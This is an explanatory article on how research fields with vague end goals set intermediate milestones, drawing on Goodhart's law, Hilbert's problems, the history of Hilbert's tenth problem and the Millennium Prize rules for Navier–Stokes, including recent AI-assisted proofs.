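# Intermediate milestones in research fields with vague end goals

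## Vague goals, milestones and what it means for one result to predict another

An intermediate milestone is a target that researchers or their funders set on the way to a larger goal, with a stated test for whether anyone has reached it. Most large projects have milestones, but they matter more in fields where researchers cannot say exactly what the larger goal is, because there the milestones are often the only targets anyone can check.

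Nobody can describe finished mathematics, for example, but in 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert listed problems for the coming century, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven problems. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held contests for driverless vehicles between 2004 and 2007. The XPRIZE Foundation, which runs technology prizes, has paid teams for partial progress. More recently, researchers have tried to divide the goal of AI alignment into parts. Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. In each case one can ask how people chose the milestones, and whether success on the easier ones made success on the hardest any more likely.

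A field's end goal is what its researchers ultimately want to achieve, whether or not anyone can define it. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly, as when doctors judge a heart drug by blood pressure instead of deaths.

### What a vague goal lacks

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, the economist and AI researcher Herbert Simon (1973) listed six features of a well-structured problem. There is a definite test for a proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between. The solver can also represent the permitted moves, and can fit anything learned along the way into the same representation. If the problem involves the physical world, the representation matches how the world behaves. Finally, all of this takes a practical amount of computation. An ill-structured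 problem falls short on one or more of these counts, and Simon thought the boundary was a matter of degree. Even chess falls short. The best move exists in principle, but a program cannot search far enough to find it. The program instead maximises an approximate score as a proxy, and the move with the highest score can still lose the game.

Simon's main example was designing a house. The client supplies a budget and some idea of the rooms, but there is no test for whether a design is the right one. The architect therefore splits the job into parts. The house is divided into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into support, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and wiring. A heating system has a specification, such as 70 degrees inside when it is 5 below outside, so someone can design one and check it. Simon called this kind of design work "well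 structured in the small, but ill structured in the large".

Milestones do much the same for a research field, and they have the same drawbacks. Simon pointed out that a designer who works part by part tends to neglect how the parts interact, and may undo an earlier solution while solving a later problem. The order matters too, because an architect who starts with the façade ends up with a different house from one who starts with the rooms. He quoted an account of how the British navy designed a battleship, in which some fourteen departments each had a fairly clear task and the hardest stage came when their requirements conflicted. So a field could pass all its milestones and still not reach its end goal.

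In the same year, Rittel and Webber (1973) gave a bleaker account in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*. They called the problems of social policy "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems of science. A wicked problem has no definitive description and no stopping rule, so planners working on urban poverty stop only because they run out of money or time. There is no final test of a solution, because it keeps having consequences, and no fixed set of permitted moves. People in a plural society also want different things, so a policy can be better or worse in somebody's judgement but not correct.

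Simon and the planners Rittel and Webber largely agree about what is missing, but they disagree about whether anyone can supply it. Simon thought that solvers add structure as they work, and that an ordinary problem-solver with a good memory can add enough of it. Rittel and Webber thought the search for a scientific basis was bound to fail, because the dispute over what counts as a solution is part of the problem. Researchers with an ill-structured goal can hope to find good milestones by being careful. If the goal is wicked, the choice of milestones is partly political, and care will not remove the disagreement.

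A vague goal is no excuse for vague milestones, because a field can have precise milestones without a precise goal. Mathematics has no definable finish, yet most of the problems on its famous lists are precise. For example, "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" is either true or false, and a computer can check a sufficiently detailed proof. A precise goal doesn't guarantee precise milestones either. The end goal may be a definite theorem while the milestone on the way is "substantial progress", which a committee has to judge.

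However, people who choose milestones precise enough to test will tend to choose what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called puzzles. In *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, he observed that a good puzzle need not be important, and that really pressing problems, such as a cure for cancer or a lasting peace, are "often not puzzles at all", largely because they may have no solution.

### Four ways to set milestones

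The simplest design is an unordered list, such as Hilbert's problems or the Clay Institute's Millennium Problems. No problem has to be solved before another, and somebody may solve the hardest one first. Researchers learn from such a list which problems respected colleagues think are worth working on. But nobody designed the problems as steps, so if solving one helps with another, the reason is a mathematical connection between them rather than the design of the list.

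The DARPA contests formed a sequence in which harder tests followed easier ones and teams that failed could return. Organisers of a sequence can see one result before they set the next test, so they can correct a milestone that turned out to be too easy or irrelevant. They can also follow the same teams across several rounds, which they cannot do with a list.

Interim awards are given within a single contest. The organiser announces the final target at the start and pays teams for reaching stated intermediate targets, as XPRIZE did in its contests for Moon landing and carbon removal. The money helps teams that are about to run out of it, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. If the paid teams later do better, it could be because the judges picked good teams or because the money kept them going.

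In the remaining design, experts sort problems into tiers, groups of roughly equal difficulty or importance, ideally before anyone has solved them. FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing AI systems, has tiers of this kind. A tier label is a forecast by the experts, and it can be wrong. It is also easy to revise afterwards, since a problem often looks simpler once it is solved. Some re-rating is honest correction, but if experts only ever re-rate solved problems downwards, the field will seem to have solved nothing hard even if it has.

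### When a measure becomes a target

When people aim at a milestone, it can become a worse measure of progress. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces through Keith Hoskin to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

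*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a score can diverge from the goal it is meant to measure, and all four can affect a milestone. The first is noise. Suppose a team's score is its true quality plus luck, and that both follow a bell curve and vary equally across teams. Then teams that score 10 points above average have a true quality that is, on average, only 5 points above the mean, even if the scoring is honest. Second, extreme scores may come from conditions in which the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds. Third, the organisers may intervene in a way that changes the score without advancing the goal, like a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them more. Fourth, the contestants may have their own aims and design their work to score well on the test instead of advancing the goal.

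El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the harm from pushing a measure depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. Pushing the measure further becomes useless for the goal in their weak form of the law and harmful to it in the strong form. Long tails make the strong form more likely, so a milestone that is often slightly wrong is much safer than one that is usually right but occasionally very wrong.

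The h-index is a well-documented case of a scientific measure losing its connection to what people used it for. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each, and universities use the number in hiring and promotion. Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, compared rankings by h-index and by scientific awards for the 1,000 most cited researchers in each of four fields. In physics, the rank correlation (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for none) stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010, then fell to 0.00 by 2019. Author lists grew over roughly the same period. The average highly cited physicist had 121 coauthors per paper in 2004 and 952 in 2019.

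This is weaker evidence for Goodhart's law than it first appears, because Koltun and Hafner linked the decline to changing authorship but did not show that anyone added authors to raise an h-index. Enormous physics collaborations have other reasons to exist. They also don't fully explain the decline, which persisted when Koltun and Hafner excluded everyone who averaged more than 100 coauthors. The researchers' data do show that a correlation measured in one decade can disappear by the next, and that the design of the index matters. When they divided each paper's citations among its authors, the resulting index had a correlation of 0.32 with awards across all four fields in 2019, compared with 0.16 for the ordinary h-index.

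### Where a predictive link comes from

A predictive link is the degree to which reaching a lower milestone raises the chance of reaching a higher one. To measure it, researchers compare the share who reached the higher milestone among those who reached the lower one with the share among those who missed the lower one. If the shares are equal, there is no link.

There may well be no link between an early milestone and the final goal. In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel complained of a "first step fallacy" in AI, the assumption that a limited early success makes the final success likely. Lehman and Stanley (2011) raised a more technical version of this worry in evolutionary computation, in which programmers breed software by selection. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, they argued that the more ambitious the objective, the less one learns from apparent closeness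 to it. For example, a robot that heads straight for the exit of a maze can end up in a dead end right beside it. In their earlier experiments with simulated robots, selecting for progress towards the exit almost always failed in the harder mazes, while selecting for any new behaviour nearly always succeeded. Human researchers can notice a dead end and turn round, so the result may not fully apply to them, but it is still a reason not to assume that the right first step will resemble a small version of the end result.

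Where a link does exist, it can have three quite different sources.

Reaching a milestone may predict reaching the goal because the technique that worked for the first also helps with the second. Or the same people may achieve both because they are capable. Or general progress, such as cheaper computers, may put both within reach at about the same time.

Labour economists face a similar question. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again. This could be because unemployment damages their prospects or because their prospects were worse all along. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, explained the difference with urns of red and black balls, where drawing a red ball means that the event happens. If everyone starts with the same urn and each red draw adds more red balls to it, past draws change the odds of later ones. Method carry-over works like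 this, and so does prize money that a team spends on the next stage. If the urns instead differ from the start and never change, a run of red draws has no effect on later ones, but an onlooker can infer from it that the urn holds a lot of red. When capable people succeed twice, their first success likewise indicates their ability without causing the second.

Heckman then studied the employment of married women. For those past their childbearing years, earlier work raised the chance of present work, even after he allowed for lasting differences between individuals. Estimates that handled those differences badly greatly overstated the effect. The same error is likely with milestones, where a raw comparison will usually make the milestone look more useful than it was.

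A milestone and a goal can also be correlated because general progress contributes to both. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a measure and a goal that share a cause. The two rise and fall together as the cause varies, but are unrelated at any fixed level of it. For example, if the shared cause is cheaper computing, a milestone reached in 2005 and a goal reached in 2010 will look connected, but the connection disappears among teams with the same computers in the same year.

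These differences matter a great deal to a funder. If methods carry over from the milestone to the goal, paying more teams to reach the milestone should bring the goal closer. If the link only reflects talent, the milestone is useful for choosing whom to fund, but helping a weak team reach it achieves little. And if general progress is responsible, passing the milestone mainly shows how far that progress has come.

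Heckman's remedy was to follow the same person through many periods. That is rarely possible here, since a team reaches an end goal once or not at all. A list of mathematical problems doesn't even have a comparison group, because the field has only one history. But a historian can sometimes establish method carry-over without any counting, by finding the earlier technique in the later proof or machine.

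### An example with 20 teams

When there are enough teams to count, the counts are usually small. Imagine a contest with 20 teams. Five reach the milestone, and two of those go on to reach the goal. One of the other 15 also reaches the goal.

| | Teams | Reached the goal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the milestone | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Missed the milestone | 15 | 1 | 6.7% |

Teams that passed the milestone were six times as likely to reach the goal, but luck alone would produce a link at least this strong about one time in seven. To calculate this, suppose that the milestone is irrelevant and that the three winners are a random draw from the 20 teams. There are 1,140 possible trios. Of these, 150 contain exactly two of the five milestone teams (10 possible pairs times 15 other teams), and 10 contain only milestone teams. So 160 of the 1,140 trios, about 14%, give a split at least as favourable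 to the milestone as the one in the table. Statisticians call this calculation Fisher's exact test. The result is weak support for a funding policy, but it does not rule out a link.

The figure is also so sensitive that one team's good or bad week can change what the organisers conclude. If all three winners had come from the five milestone teams, the chance would have been 0.9%. If only one had, it would have been 60%. With 40 teams and the same shares, the figure falls to about 2.6%, but few contests with a serious end goal attract 40 serious teams, and most historical cases are no larger than the invented one.

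Studying more teams would not reveal why the milestone and the goal are linked. A larger field might have 500 teams, 100 of them strong and 400 weak. A strong team has a 50% chance of reaching the milestone and an independent 50% chance of reaching the goal. For a weak team, each chance is 5%. On average, 70 teams reach the milestone, and 26 of them (37%) reach the goal. Of the 430 that miss the milestone, 44 (10%) reach the goal. Teams that reach the milestone are still more than three times as likely to reach the goal, even though reaching the milestone did not help any of them.

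Real contests add other distortions. Teams choose whether to enter, and organisers choose whom to admit. A team that misses the milestone often loses its sponsors and stops trying, which partly explains its failure to reach the goal. Some organisers allow only teams that passed an early round into the final, so the other teams' success rate is necessarily zero.

Hindsight probably does more harm than any of these. A historian who knows how a problem was solved can choose milestones only from the successful route, leaving out promising results that led nowhere. Every milestone will then appear to have led to the goal. The safest evidence comes from milestones that somebody wrote down, together with the test, before the work began.

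## Hilbert's problems of 1900

David Hilbert spoke at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris on 8 August 1900, in the section on history and bibliography rather than to the whole congress. He had prepared 23 problems but had time to read out only ten. The Göttingen academy printed the full set later that year.

In *Mathematical Problems*, the English translation of the lecture, Hilbert (1902) began by describing what makes a problem good. It should be clear, by the standard of an old French mathematician who wanted to be able to explain a theory to the first person he met in the street. It should be hard enough to tempt people but "not completely inaccessible, lest it mock at our efforts". It should also lead to new mathematics. One of his examples was Fermat's last theorem, which says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The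 theorem seemed useless, but Ernst Kummer's attempts to prove it had produced a new theory of factorisation that number theorists now relied on. Nobody had proved the theorem by 1900, so in Hilbert's view a problem could provide much of its benefit before anyone solved it.

Hilbert also thought that when researchers can't solve a problem, the usual reason is that nobody has properly solved some simpler problem first. His advice, which comes close to the idea of a milestone, was to find that simpler problem and solve it with methods that generalise. He mostly left it to others to find the simpler problems behind his 23.

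Hilbert numbered the problems by subject. The first two concern the foundations of mathematics, and the next four cover geometry, continuous groups and physics. The seventh to twelfth are in number theory, the next six are a mix of algebra and geometry, and the last five are in analysis. A problem's number therefore does not indicate its difficulty. Max Dehn, Hilbert's former student, solved the third within a year, while the best-known part of the eighth, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers, was not solved until November 2026.

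### From exact questions to whole programmes

Dehn's problem was precisely stated. Any polygon can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into any other polygon of the same area. Hilbert suspected that this fails for solids, and asked for two tetrahedra with equal bases and equal heights (so equal volumes) for which no such cutting works. Dehn found a quantity, computed from the lengths of a solid's edges and the angles between the faces that meet there, that stays the same however the solid is cut and reassembled. He then found two tetrahedra of the required kind for which this quantity differs, so anyone who could follow the argument could see that the problem was solved.

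The sixth problem asks for axioms for the parts of physics in which mathematics is important, starting with probability and mechanics. Andrei Kolmogorov gave probability its standard axioms in 1933. In 2025 Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma derived equations of fluid flow from the motion of colliding spheres, a step from atoms to continuous matter of the sort Hilbert had mentioned. Both results are clearly progress, but nobody can say how many more it would take to finish, particularly as physics has changed so much since 1900. The twenty-third problem asks only for further development of the calculus of variations, the study of curves and surfaces that minimise some quantity. Hilbert knew that this broke his own rule, and said that he had kept the earlier problems as definite as he could but wanted to close with a general one because the subject deserved more attention.

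Other problems were precise but assumed an answer that turned out to be impossible. In the second problem, Hilbert asked for a proof that the axioms of arithmetic can never lead to a contradiction. He also hoped that mathematics would be complete, with every statement either provable or refutable. Kurt Gödel ended that hope in the 1930s, as Quanta Magazine (2025) recounts, and also showed that a consistent system containing ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Gerhard Gentzen did prove arithmetic consistent in 1936, using a principle from outside it, but mathematicians still disagree about whether his proof is what Hilbert asked for. In his lecture, Hilbert had explicitly accepted a proof of impossibility as a way of settling a problem.

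Nobody keeps an official score. Wikipedia's editors kept the following one in the mid-2020s:

| Status | Problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by general agreement | 3, 7, 10, 14, 17, 18, 19, 20, 21 | 9 |
| Solved in part, or with dispute about whether the answer counts | 1, 2, 5, 6, 9, 11, 12, 15, 22 | 9 |
| Unsolved | 8, 13, 16 | 3 |
| Too vague ever to call solved | 4, 23 | 2 |

The eighth problem's status has since changed, but only in part, because the problem also includes Goldbach's conjecture and a question about pairs of primes. Someone counting more strictly would move the sixth problem to the bottom row. The middle row is as large as the top one, so much of the list is open to dispute, even though Hilbert insisted on clarity. The status of a problem in the top row has also been revised. Josip Plemelj published a solution to the twenty-first problem, on differential equations,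 in 1908, and mathematicians accepted it for some 80 years, until Andrei Bolibrukh found a counterexample in 1989.

### The tenth problem, step by step

Hilbert's tenth problem was not among the ten he read out, but it has become the best case on his list for studying intermediate steps. Mathematicians stated the decisive step long before anyone reached it.

A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, such as x² + y² = z², to be solved in whole numbers. Koymans and Pagano (2026), in *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings*, quote Hilbert's request "to devise a process" that determines in finitely many operations whether any given equation of this kind has a solution. This wording implies that such a process exists. Nobody in 1900 could have proved that none exists, because there was no mathematical definition of a process. Alonzo Church and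 Alan Turing supplied one in 1936. It follows from their work that a computer can list the members of some sets of numbers one after another, although no program can decide, for every number, whether it will ever appear in the list.

Around 1950 the American logician Martin Davis conjectured that for every listable set there is a Diophantine equation with a parameter *a* that has a solution exactly when *a* belongs to the set. If Davis was right, Hilbert's process could not exist, because it would decide membership in the undecidable sets.

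In 1952 Julia Robinson found a condition that was key to the problem. She showed that exponentiation, the relation *c* = *a*ᵇ, could be expressed by polynomial equations alone if there were a single polynomial equation in which one unknown, *y*, outgrew every fixed power of another, *x*, but did not grow too fast (staying below *x* to the power *x*, say). She could not find such an equation.

Davis, Hilary Putnam and Robinson proved the second half in 1961 by showing that Davis's conjecture holds if the equations may also contain variable exponents, as in 2ˣ + y = z². Davis and Putnam's first version had relied on an unproved assumption, that there are arbitrarily long runs of evenly spaced primes (such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29), and Robinson found a way to do without it. Only Robinson's own condition remained to be met. Yuri Matiyasevich, who was 22, met it in January 1970 using the Fibonacci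 numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...), in which each number is the sum of the previous two. They grow exponentially, and he found polynomial equations that link *n* to the Fibonacci number in position 2*n*.

The 1961 milestone is closely linked to the end result, since the 1961 theorem is one half of the final proof. Mathematicians could prove in advance that meeting Robinson's condition would complete the proof, but there was considerable doubt about whether anyone could meet it. Georg Kreisel, reviewing the 1961 paper for *Mathematical Reviews*, thought it only superficially related to Hilbert's problem, because it seemed implausible to him that equations of a fixed size could define every listable set, though this turned out to be true.

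### The same question for fractions

Matiyasevich's theorem does not settle the case where the unknowns may be fractions. An equation such as 2x = 1 has a fractional solution but no whole-number one, so an algorithm might conceivably exist for fractions even though none exists for whole numbers. This version of the tenth problem was still open in 2008, when Poonen explained the problem for a general mathematical audience.

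The obvious plan was to find a polynomial equation, with fractions as its unknowns, that has a solution exactly when one chosen unknown is a whole number. Mathematicians call this a Diophantine definition of ℤ (the whole numbers, including negative ones) in ℚ (the fractions). It would let them translate a question about whole numbers into one about fractions, so an algorithm for fractions would also work for whole numbers.

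Progress on this plan came in steps over decades. Robinson had defined the whole numbers among the fractions in 1949, but her definition mixed the phrases "for every" and "there exists" in a complicated way. *ℤ is diophantine over ℚ with 26 unknowns* (Sun, 2026) lists the later steps. In 2009 Bjorn Poonen simplified the pattern to some "for every" phrases followed by some "there exists" phrases. In 2016 Jochen Koenigsmann showed that polynomial equations can pick out the fractions that are *not* whole numbers, which gives a definition with only "for every" phrases. The plan required a definition with only "there exists" phrases, which would be impossible if a conjecture Barry Mazur made in the 1990s about the geometry of fractional solutions were true.

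On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, one of several hundred mathematical results in the same release. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, the proof runs to 62 pages and does not use a definition of ℤ in ℚ. Kozachinskiy, Pasten and Vidaux (2026), in *Why should ℤ be Diophantine in ℚ?*, trace its core strategy to Thanases Pheidas rather than to the ladder. In 2000 Pheidas published a paper he described as "an effort to prove" the result. He proposed using an elliptic curve, a type of cubic curve whose points can be added together, chosen so that the multiples P, 2P, 3P and so on of a single point P could stand in for the whole numbers. He combined this with a test for fractions whose denominators are, in effect, perfect squares. OpenAI's preprint does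 not cite Pheidas, although Kozachinskiy and colleagues point out that it uses the letter Φ for the same kind of test. The ideas that carried over therefore came mainly from an unfinished attempt, which would have earned no credit under a scheme that scored only completed milestones.

OpenAI's argument also depends on two other preprints from the same release, both on hard questions about elliptic curves and related objects. In *On Hilbert's tenth problem for number fields*, Pasten and Vidaux (2026) wrote on 19 November that as far as they knew nobody had yet verified the argument. By then the result no longer depended on it. Two AI-generated preprints of 5 November had given a definition of ℤ in ℚ after all. One still assumed OpenAI's three papers, but the other, by Elliot Glazer, was self-contained. Ashay Burungale then found a more readable proof, with AI assistance, that avoids OpenAI's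 two supporting results. Pasten and Vidaux considered it safe to treat Burungale's proof as complete, while other researchers were still checking Glazer's.

Burungale has since revised the argument with Manjul Bhargava. Their paper, *A Diophantine definition of ℤ in ℚ* (2026), represents the whole number *n* by the point *n*P on an elliptic curve, so that adding points adds the numbers. Multiplication then needs only a way to recognise squares, because 2*mn* = (*m* + *n*)² − *m*² − *n*². Most of the proof shows that equations can express "this point stands for the square of that one". The last step uses the fact that if a fraction *q* with denominator *d* is not a whole number, it lies at least 1/*d* away from every whole number. So if equations can force *q* and some whole number to lie in an interval shorter than 1/*d*, *q* must be that whole number.

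Their proof shows that Mazur's conjecture is false. It also relies on long runs of evenly spaced primes, whose existence Davis and Putnam had to assume in the 1950s and Ben Green and Terence Tao proved in 2004.

An early version of the definition, by Gabriel Conant and colleagues, needed 221 auxiliary unknowns, and within weeks Sun had reduced the number to 26. Pasten and Vidaux studied the next case, in which the unknowns may also involve a square root such as √2. They proved that no algorithm exists there either, provided that the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, holds in that setting.

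### Hilbert's forecast

According to a well-known story, Hilbert himself misjudged the relative difficulty of three problems. In a lecture in about 1920, he is supposed to have said that he might live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that the youngest people in the room might live to see a proof of Fermat's last theorem. But he reportedly thought nobody present would see a proof that 2 to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it is not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. That number was an example in his seventh problem.

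The problems were solved in exactly the reverse order. In 1929 Alexander Gelfond proved a related case, for exponents involving the square root of a negative number. Rodion Kuzmin adapted Gelfond's method the next year to cover 2 to the power √2, and in 1934 Gelfond and Theodor Schneider independently settled the general question. Andrew Wiles finished proving Fermat's last theorem in 1994. The Riemann hypothesis came last. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, dates its AI-assisted proof to 20 November 2026.

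The story comes from Constance Reid's 1970 biography of Hilbert, which attributes it to the number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel, who was in the audience. Siegel was highly qualified to report the mathematics, and according to Reid he wrote to Hilbert in about 1930 to remind him of the remark. But the exact words deserve little trust, because they are one person's memory of a lecture, printed half a century later, and the remark had become a better story by then.

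The gist is more believable, because it fits what Hilbert had printed in 1900. He called the seventh problem very difficult and said it would need entirely new methods, while under the eighth he praised recent essential progress on prime numbers. He seems to have judged how close each problem was to a solution by the recent progress on it. That is a natural way to forecast, but it failed badly here. The progress on primes did not lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the new methods for the seventh problem arrived within a decade of his later lecture. However, three problems can be solved in only six orders, so guessing would produce a complete reversal one time in six. The story is a good reason to distrust one expert's ranking, but it cannot show that experts in general rank problems no better than chance.

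### Did the list steer mathematics?

Koymans and Pagano call the list "extremely influential". Hermann Weyl, another of Hilbert's students, said that anyone who solved one of the problems joined the "honors class" of the profession. This prestige can draw people to a problem. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), which includes mathematicians' reactions to OpenAI's release, Henry Wilton describes open problems as a resource that gives the field structure and "a yardstick for progress". He says they have only the value that mathematicians have given them.

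Historians who doubt that the list directed twentieth-century mathematics point to how much it left out. It has little on topology and nothing on the theory of integration that Henri Lebesgue was about to publish, and both became central to the field. Hilbert himself did not follow the list closely. Within months of the lecture he heard about Ivar Fredholm's work on integral equations and turned to that subject, which is not among the 23 problems. Hilbert spaces came out of this work. The audience in Paris did not sense a turning point either. In the short discussion afterwards, Giuseppe Peano remarked that his colleague Alessandro Padoa had already dealt with the second problem.

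It is also unclear how much of the later work Hilbert's list caused. Georg Cantor's continuum problem (the first on the list) and the Riemann hypothesis were famous before 1900, and mathematicians would have worked on them anyway. Because Hilbert chose well, his list would look influential even if it had no effect. The problems that he made famous himself, such as the tenth, are a better test. Davis took up the tenth after reading a remark by his teacher Emil Post that it "begs for an unsolvability proof", and Robinson said that for years she wished for its solution whenever she blew out her birthday candles. The list clearly mattered to both of them, and it helps to explain why people kept working on the problem for decades. Yet the most important step towards solving it, Robinson's work on her condition, began with a question that was not on the list. The logician Alfred Tarski had asked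 whether polynomial equations could pick out the powers of 2.

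## The Millennium Prize rules and the Navier–Stokes problem

The Clay Mathematics Institute announced its seven Millennium Prize Problems in Paris on 24 May 2000, a century after Hilbert's lecture in the same city. Hilbert had left later mathematicians to decide what would count as solving his problems, and they still disagree about several of them. The institute settled more of this in advance by having an expert write an official statement of each problem and by drawing up rules for awarding each $1 million prize. There is no deadline, according to *Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute's book of the official statements.

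### What wins the prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, last revised in 2018, restricts the prize to a complete solution of the problem as officially worded. The solution must normally have appeared in a refereed publication of worldwide repute, at least two years must have passed since then, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. The institute decides whether to appoint a committee of three or more people to examine the work only after these conditions are met. Nobody can submit a solution directly, because a plausible one would be "effectively unmissable." A paper on a closely related question does not count, however important it is.

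Partial progress earns almost nothing at the time. The institute may pay a small award for a counterexample that forces it to reword a problem, though not for Navier–Stokes or P versus NP, where an answer in either direction wins the full prize. It may also credit or pay the author of earlier published work, but only after someone else has solved the problem with a proof that depended crucially on that work.

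On 4 December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* restated three reasons for creating the prizes: to show the public that important problems remain unsolved, "to emphasize the abiding value of working towards a solution", and to recognise historic achievements. The rules fit the second aim poorly, because they pay nothing for work towards a solution unless somebody reaches one.

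The statement came two weeks after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, had verified it. Such a check is about as strong as evidence of correctness can be, provided that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant. But the institute wrote that the principles behind its rules "concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", and that the path to a "rigorous human understanding" of the Riemann proof would be arduous.

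There is a good case for this position. The institute chose these problems because solving them should produce new structures and methods, and people can't use the methods in a proof that nobody can follow. But the final decision still depends on whether mathematicians understand the proof, which is a matter of judgement, even though the institute has an exact statement of each problem and, nowadays, an almost exact test of whether someone has solved it.

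### Four ways to settle Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. Write u for the velocity at each point and time, p for the pressure, ν for the viscosity (internal friction) and f for any outside force, such as gravity. For a fluid of constant density, in suitable units,

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f  and  ∇·u = 0.

The first equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid. The left side is the parcel's acceleration, and the term (u·∇)u accounts for the parcel moving to places where the flow is different. The right side has, in order, friction with the surrounding fluid (which evens out differences in velocity), the push from pressure differences, and the outside force. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. Without viscosity (ν = 0), these become the simpler Euler equations.

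Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth stays smooth for ever, or whether the velocity can grow without limit in a finite time, which they call blow-up. Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official statement, which the institute now posts with later corrections as *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (2022). He asked for a proof of any one of four claims:

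- (A) With no outside force, every smooth initial flow in unbounded space leads to a flow that stays smooth for all time.
- (B) The same holds for flows that repeat periodically in space.
- (C) In unbounded space, there is a smooth initial flow and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution lasts for all time.
- (D) The same breakdown can happen in a periodic flow.

(In unbounded space, the initial flow and the force must also fade rapidly far away, and the energy must stay finite.)

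Fefferman set f to zero in (A) and (B) but allowed a smooth force in (C) and (D), because he wanted to give "reasonable leeway to solvers". As a result, (C) is not the negation of (A), and both could have been true if solutions always stayed smooth without an external force but some smooth force could make one break down. Two teams could then have met the official conditions with answers that sounded contradictory.

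Claim (C) would be easy to prove if the force did not have to be smooth. Anyone could pick a velocity that becomes infinite, put it into the equation and define the force f as whatever is left over. Normally f would become infinite too. Under (C), f and all its rates of change must stay finite, so as the velocity grows, the enormous terms for acceleration, friction and pressure have to cancel almost exactly.

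### Milestones that pointed towards smoothness

By 2000 mathematicians had proved several partial results, most of which seemed to favour (A). In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist for all time if they are allowed to be rough. Olga Ladyzhenskaya later proved that two-dimensional flows stay smooth. In 1982 Luis Caffarelli, Robert Kohn and Louis Nirenberg showed that if singularities (points where the velocity becomes infinite) exist, they are too sparse to fill even a short curve in space and time. According to *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026), notes from a lecture by the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano, this result encouraged people to expect none. But one singular point is enough for blow-up, and the solution in the proof that eventually settled (C) has exactly one.

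Fefferman had warned in the official statement that the two-dimensional theorem "gives no hint about the three-dimensional case". One reason is that kinetic energy scales differently in three dimensions. Shrinking any unforced flow to half its width in every direction and doubling its speed gives another solution of the equations, which evolves four times as fast. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of the speed times the area of the region in two dimensions, or its volume in three. Doubling the speed by itself would multiply the energy by 4. In two dimensions the area falls to a quarter, so the energy stays the same, but in three dimensions the volume falls to an eighth, so the energy halves. A three-dimensional flow could in principle keep concentrating in this way and reach any speed with finite energy, so the energy bound that mathematicians relied on could not rule out blow-up.

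Terence Tao strengthened the point by altering the equations so that they kept the same energy law but blew up. This showed that any proof of (A) would have to use some finer property of the real equations. The result was useful, but it did not settle whether (A) was true.

### From a cylinder to open space

On the blow-up side, every main result before November 2026 left out viscosity, added walls or used an outside force:

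| Result | Viscosity | Walls | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Hou, 2023 | No (Euler) | Cylinder | None |
| Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, 2023 | No (Euler) | None | Rough |
| Buckmaster and Alpöge, September 2026 | No (Euler) | None | Smooth |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | No (Euler) | None | None |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Yes | None | Smooth |
| Buckmaster and Alpöge, November 2026 | Yes | None | None |

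Either of the last two results would satisfy (C), since zero counts as a smooth force. The results cannot all be ranked from weaker to stronger. Chen and Hou needed a wall, while Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa needed a force instead, so neither result implies the other.

The search began with simulations, which had given misleading results before. In 1993 Robert Kerr simulated a pair of vortex tubes spinning in opposite directions and found signs of blow-up in the Euler equations. The signs disappeared when Thomas Hou and a colleague repeated the work at much higher resolution. In 2013 Hou and Guo Luo simulated an Euler flow in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions, and found rapid growth near the wall that persisted at higher resolution.

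About ten years later, Jiajie Chen and Hou turned the cylinder simulation into a proof. They computed an approximate solution that keeps its shape as it shrinks, and showed that small deviations from it die away. They then proved that an exact solution lies close to the approximate one, using a computer to track ranges guaranteed to contain the true numbers. The wall is essential to this blow-up. Fefferman explained in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that without a boundary, "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff".

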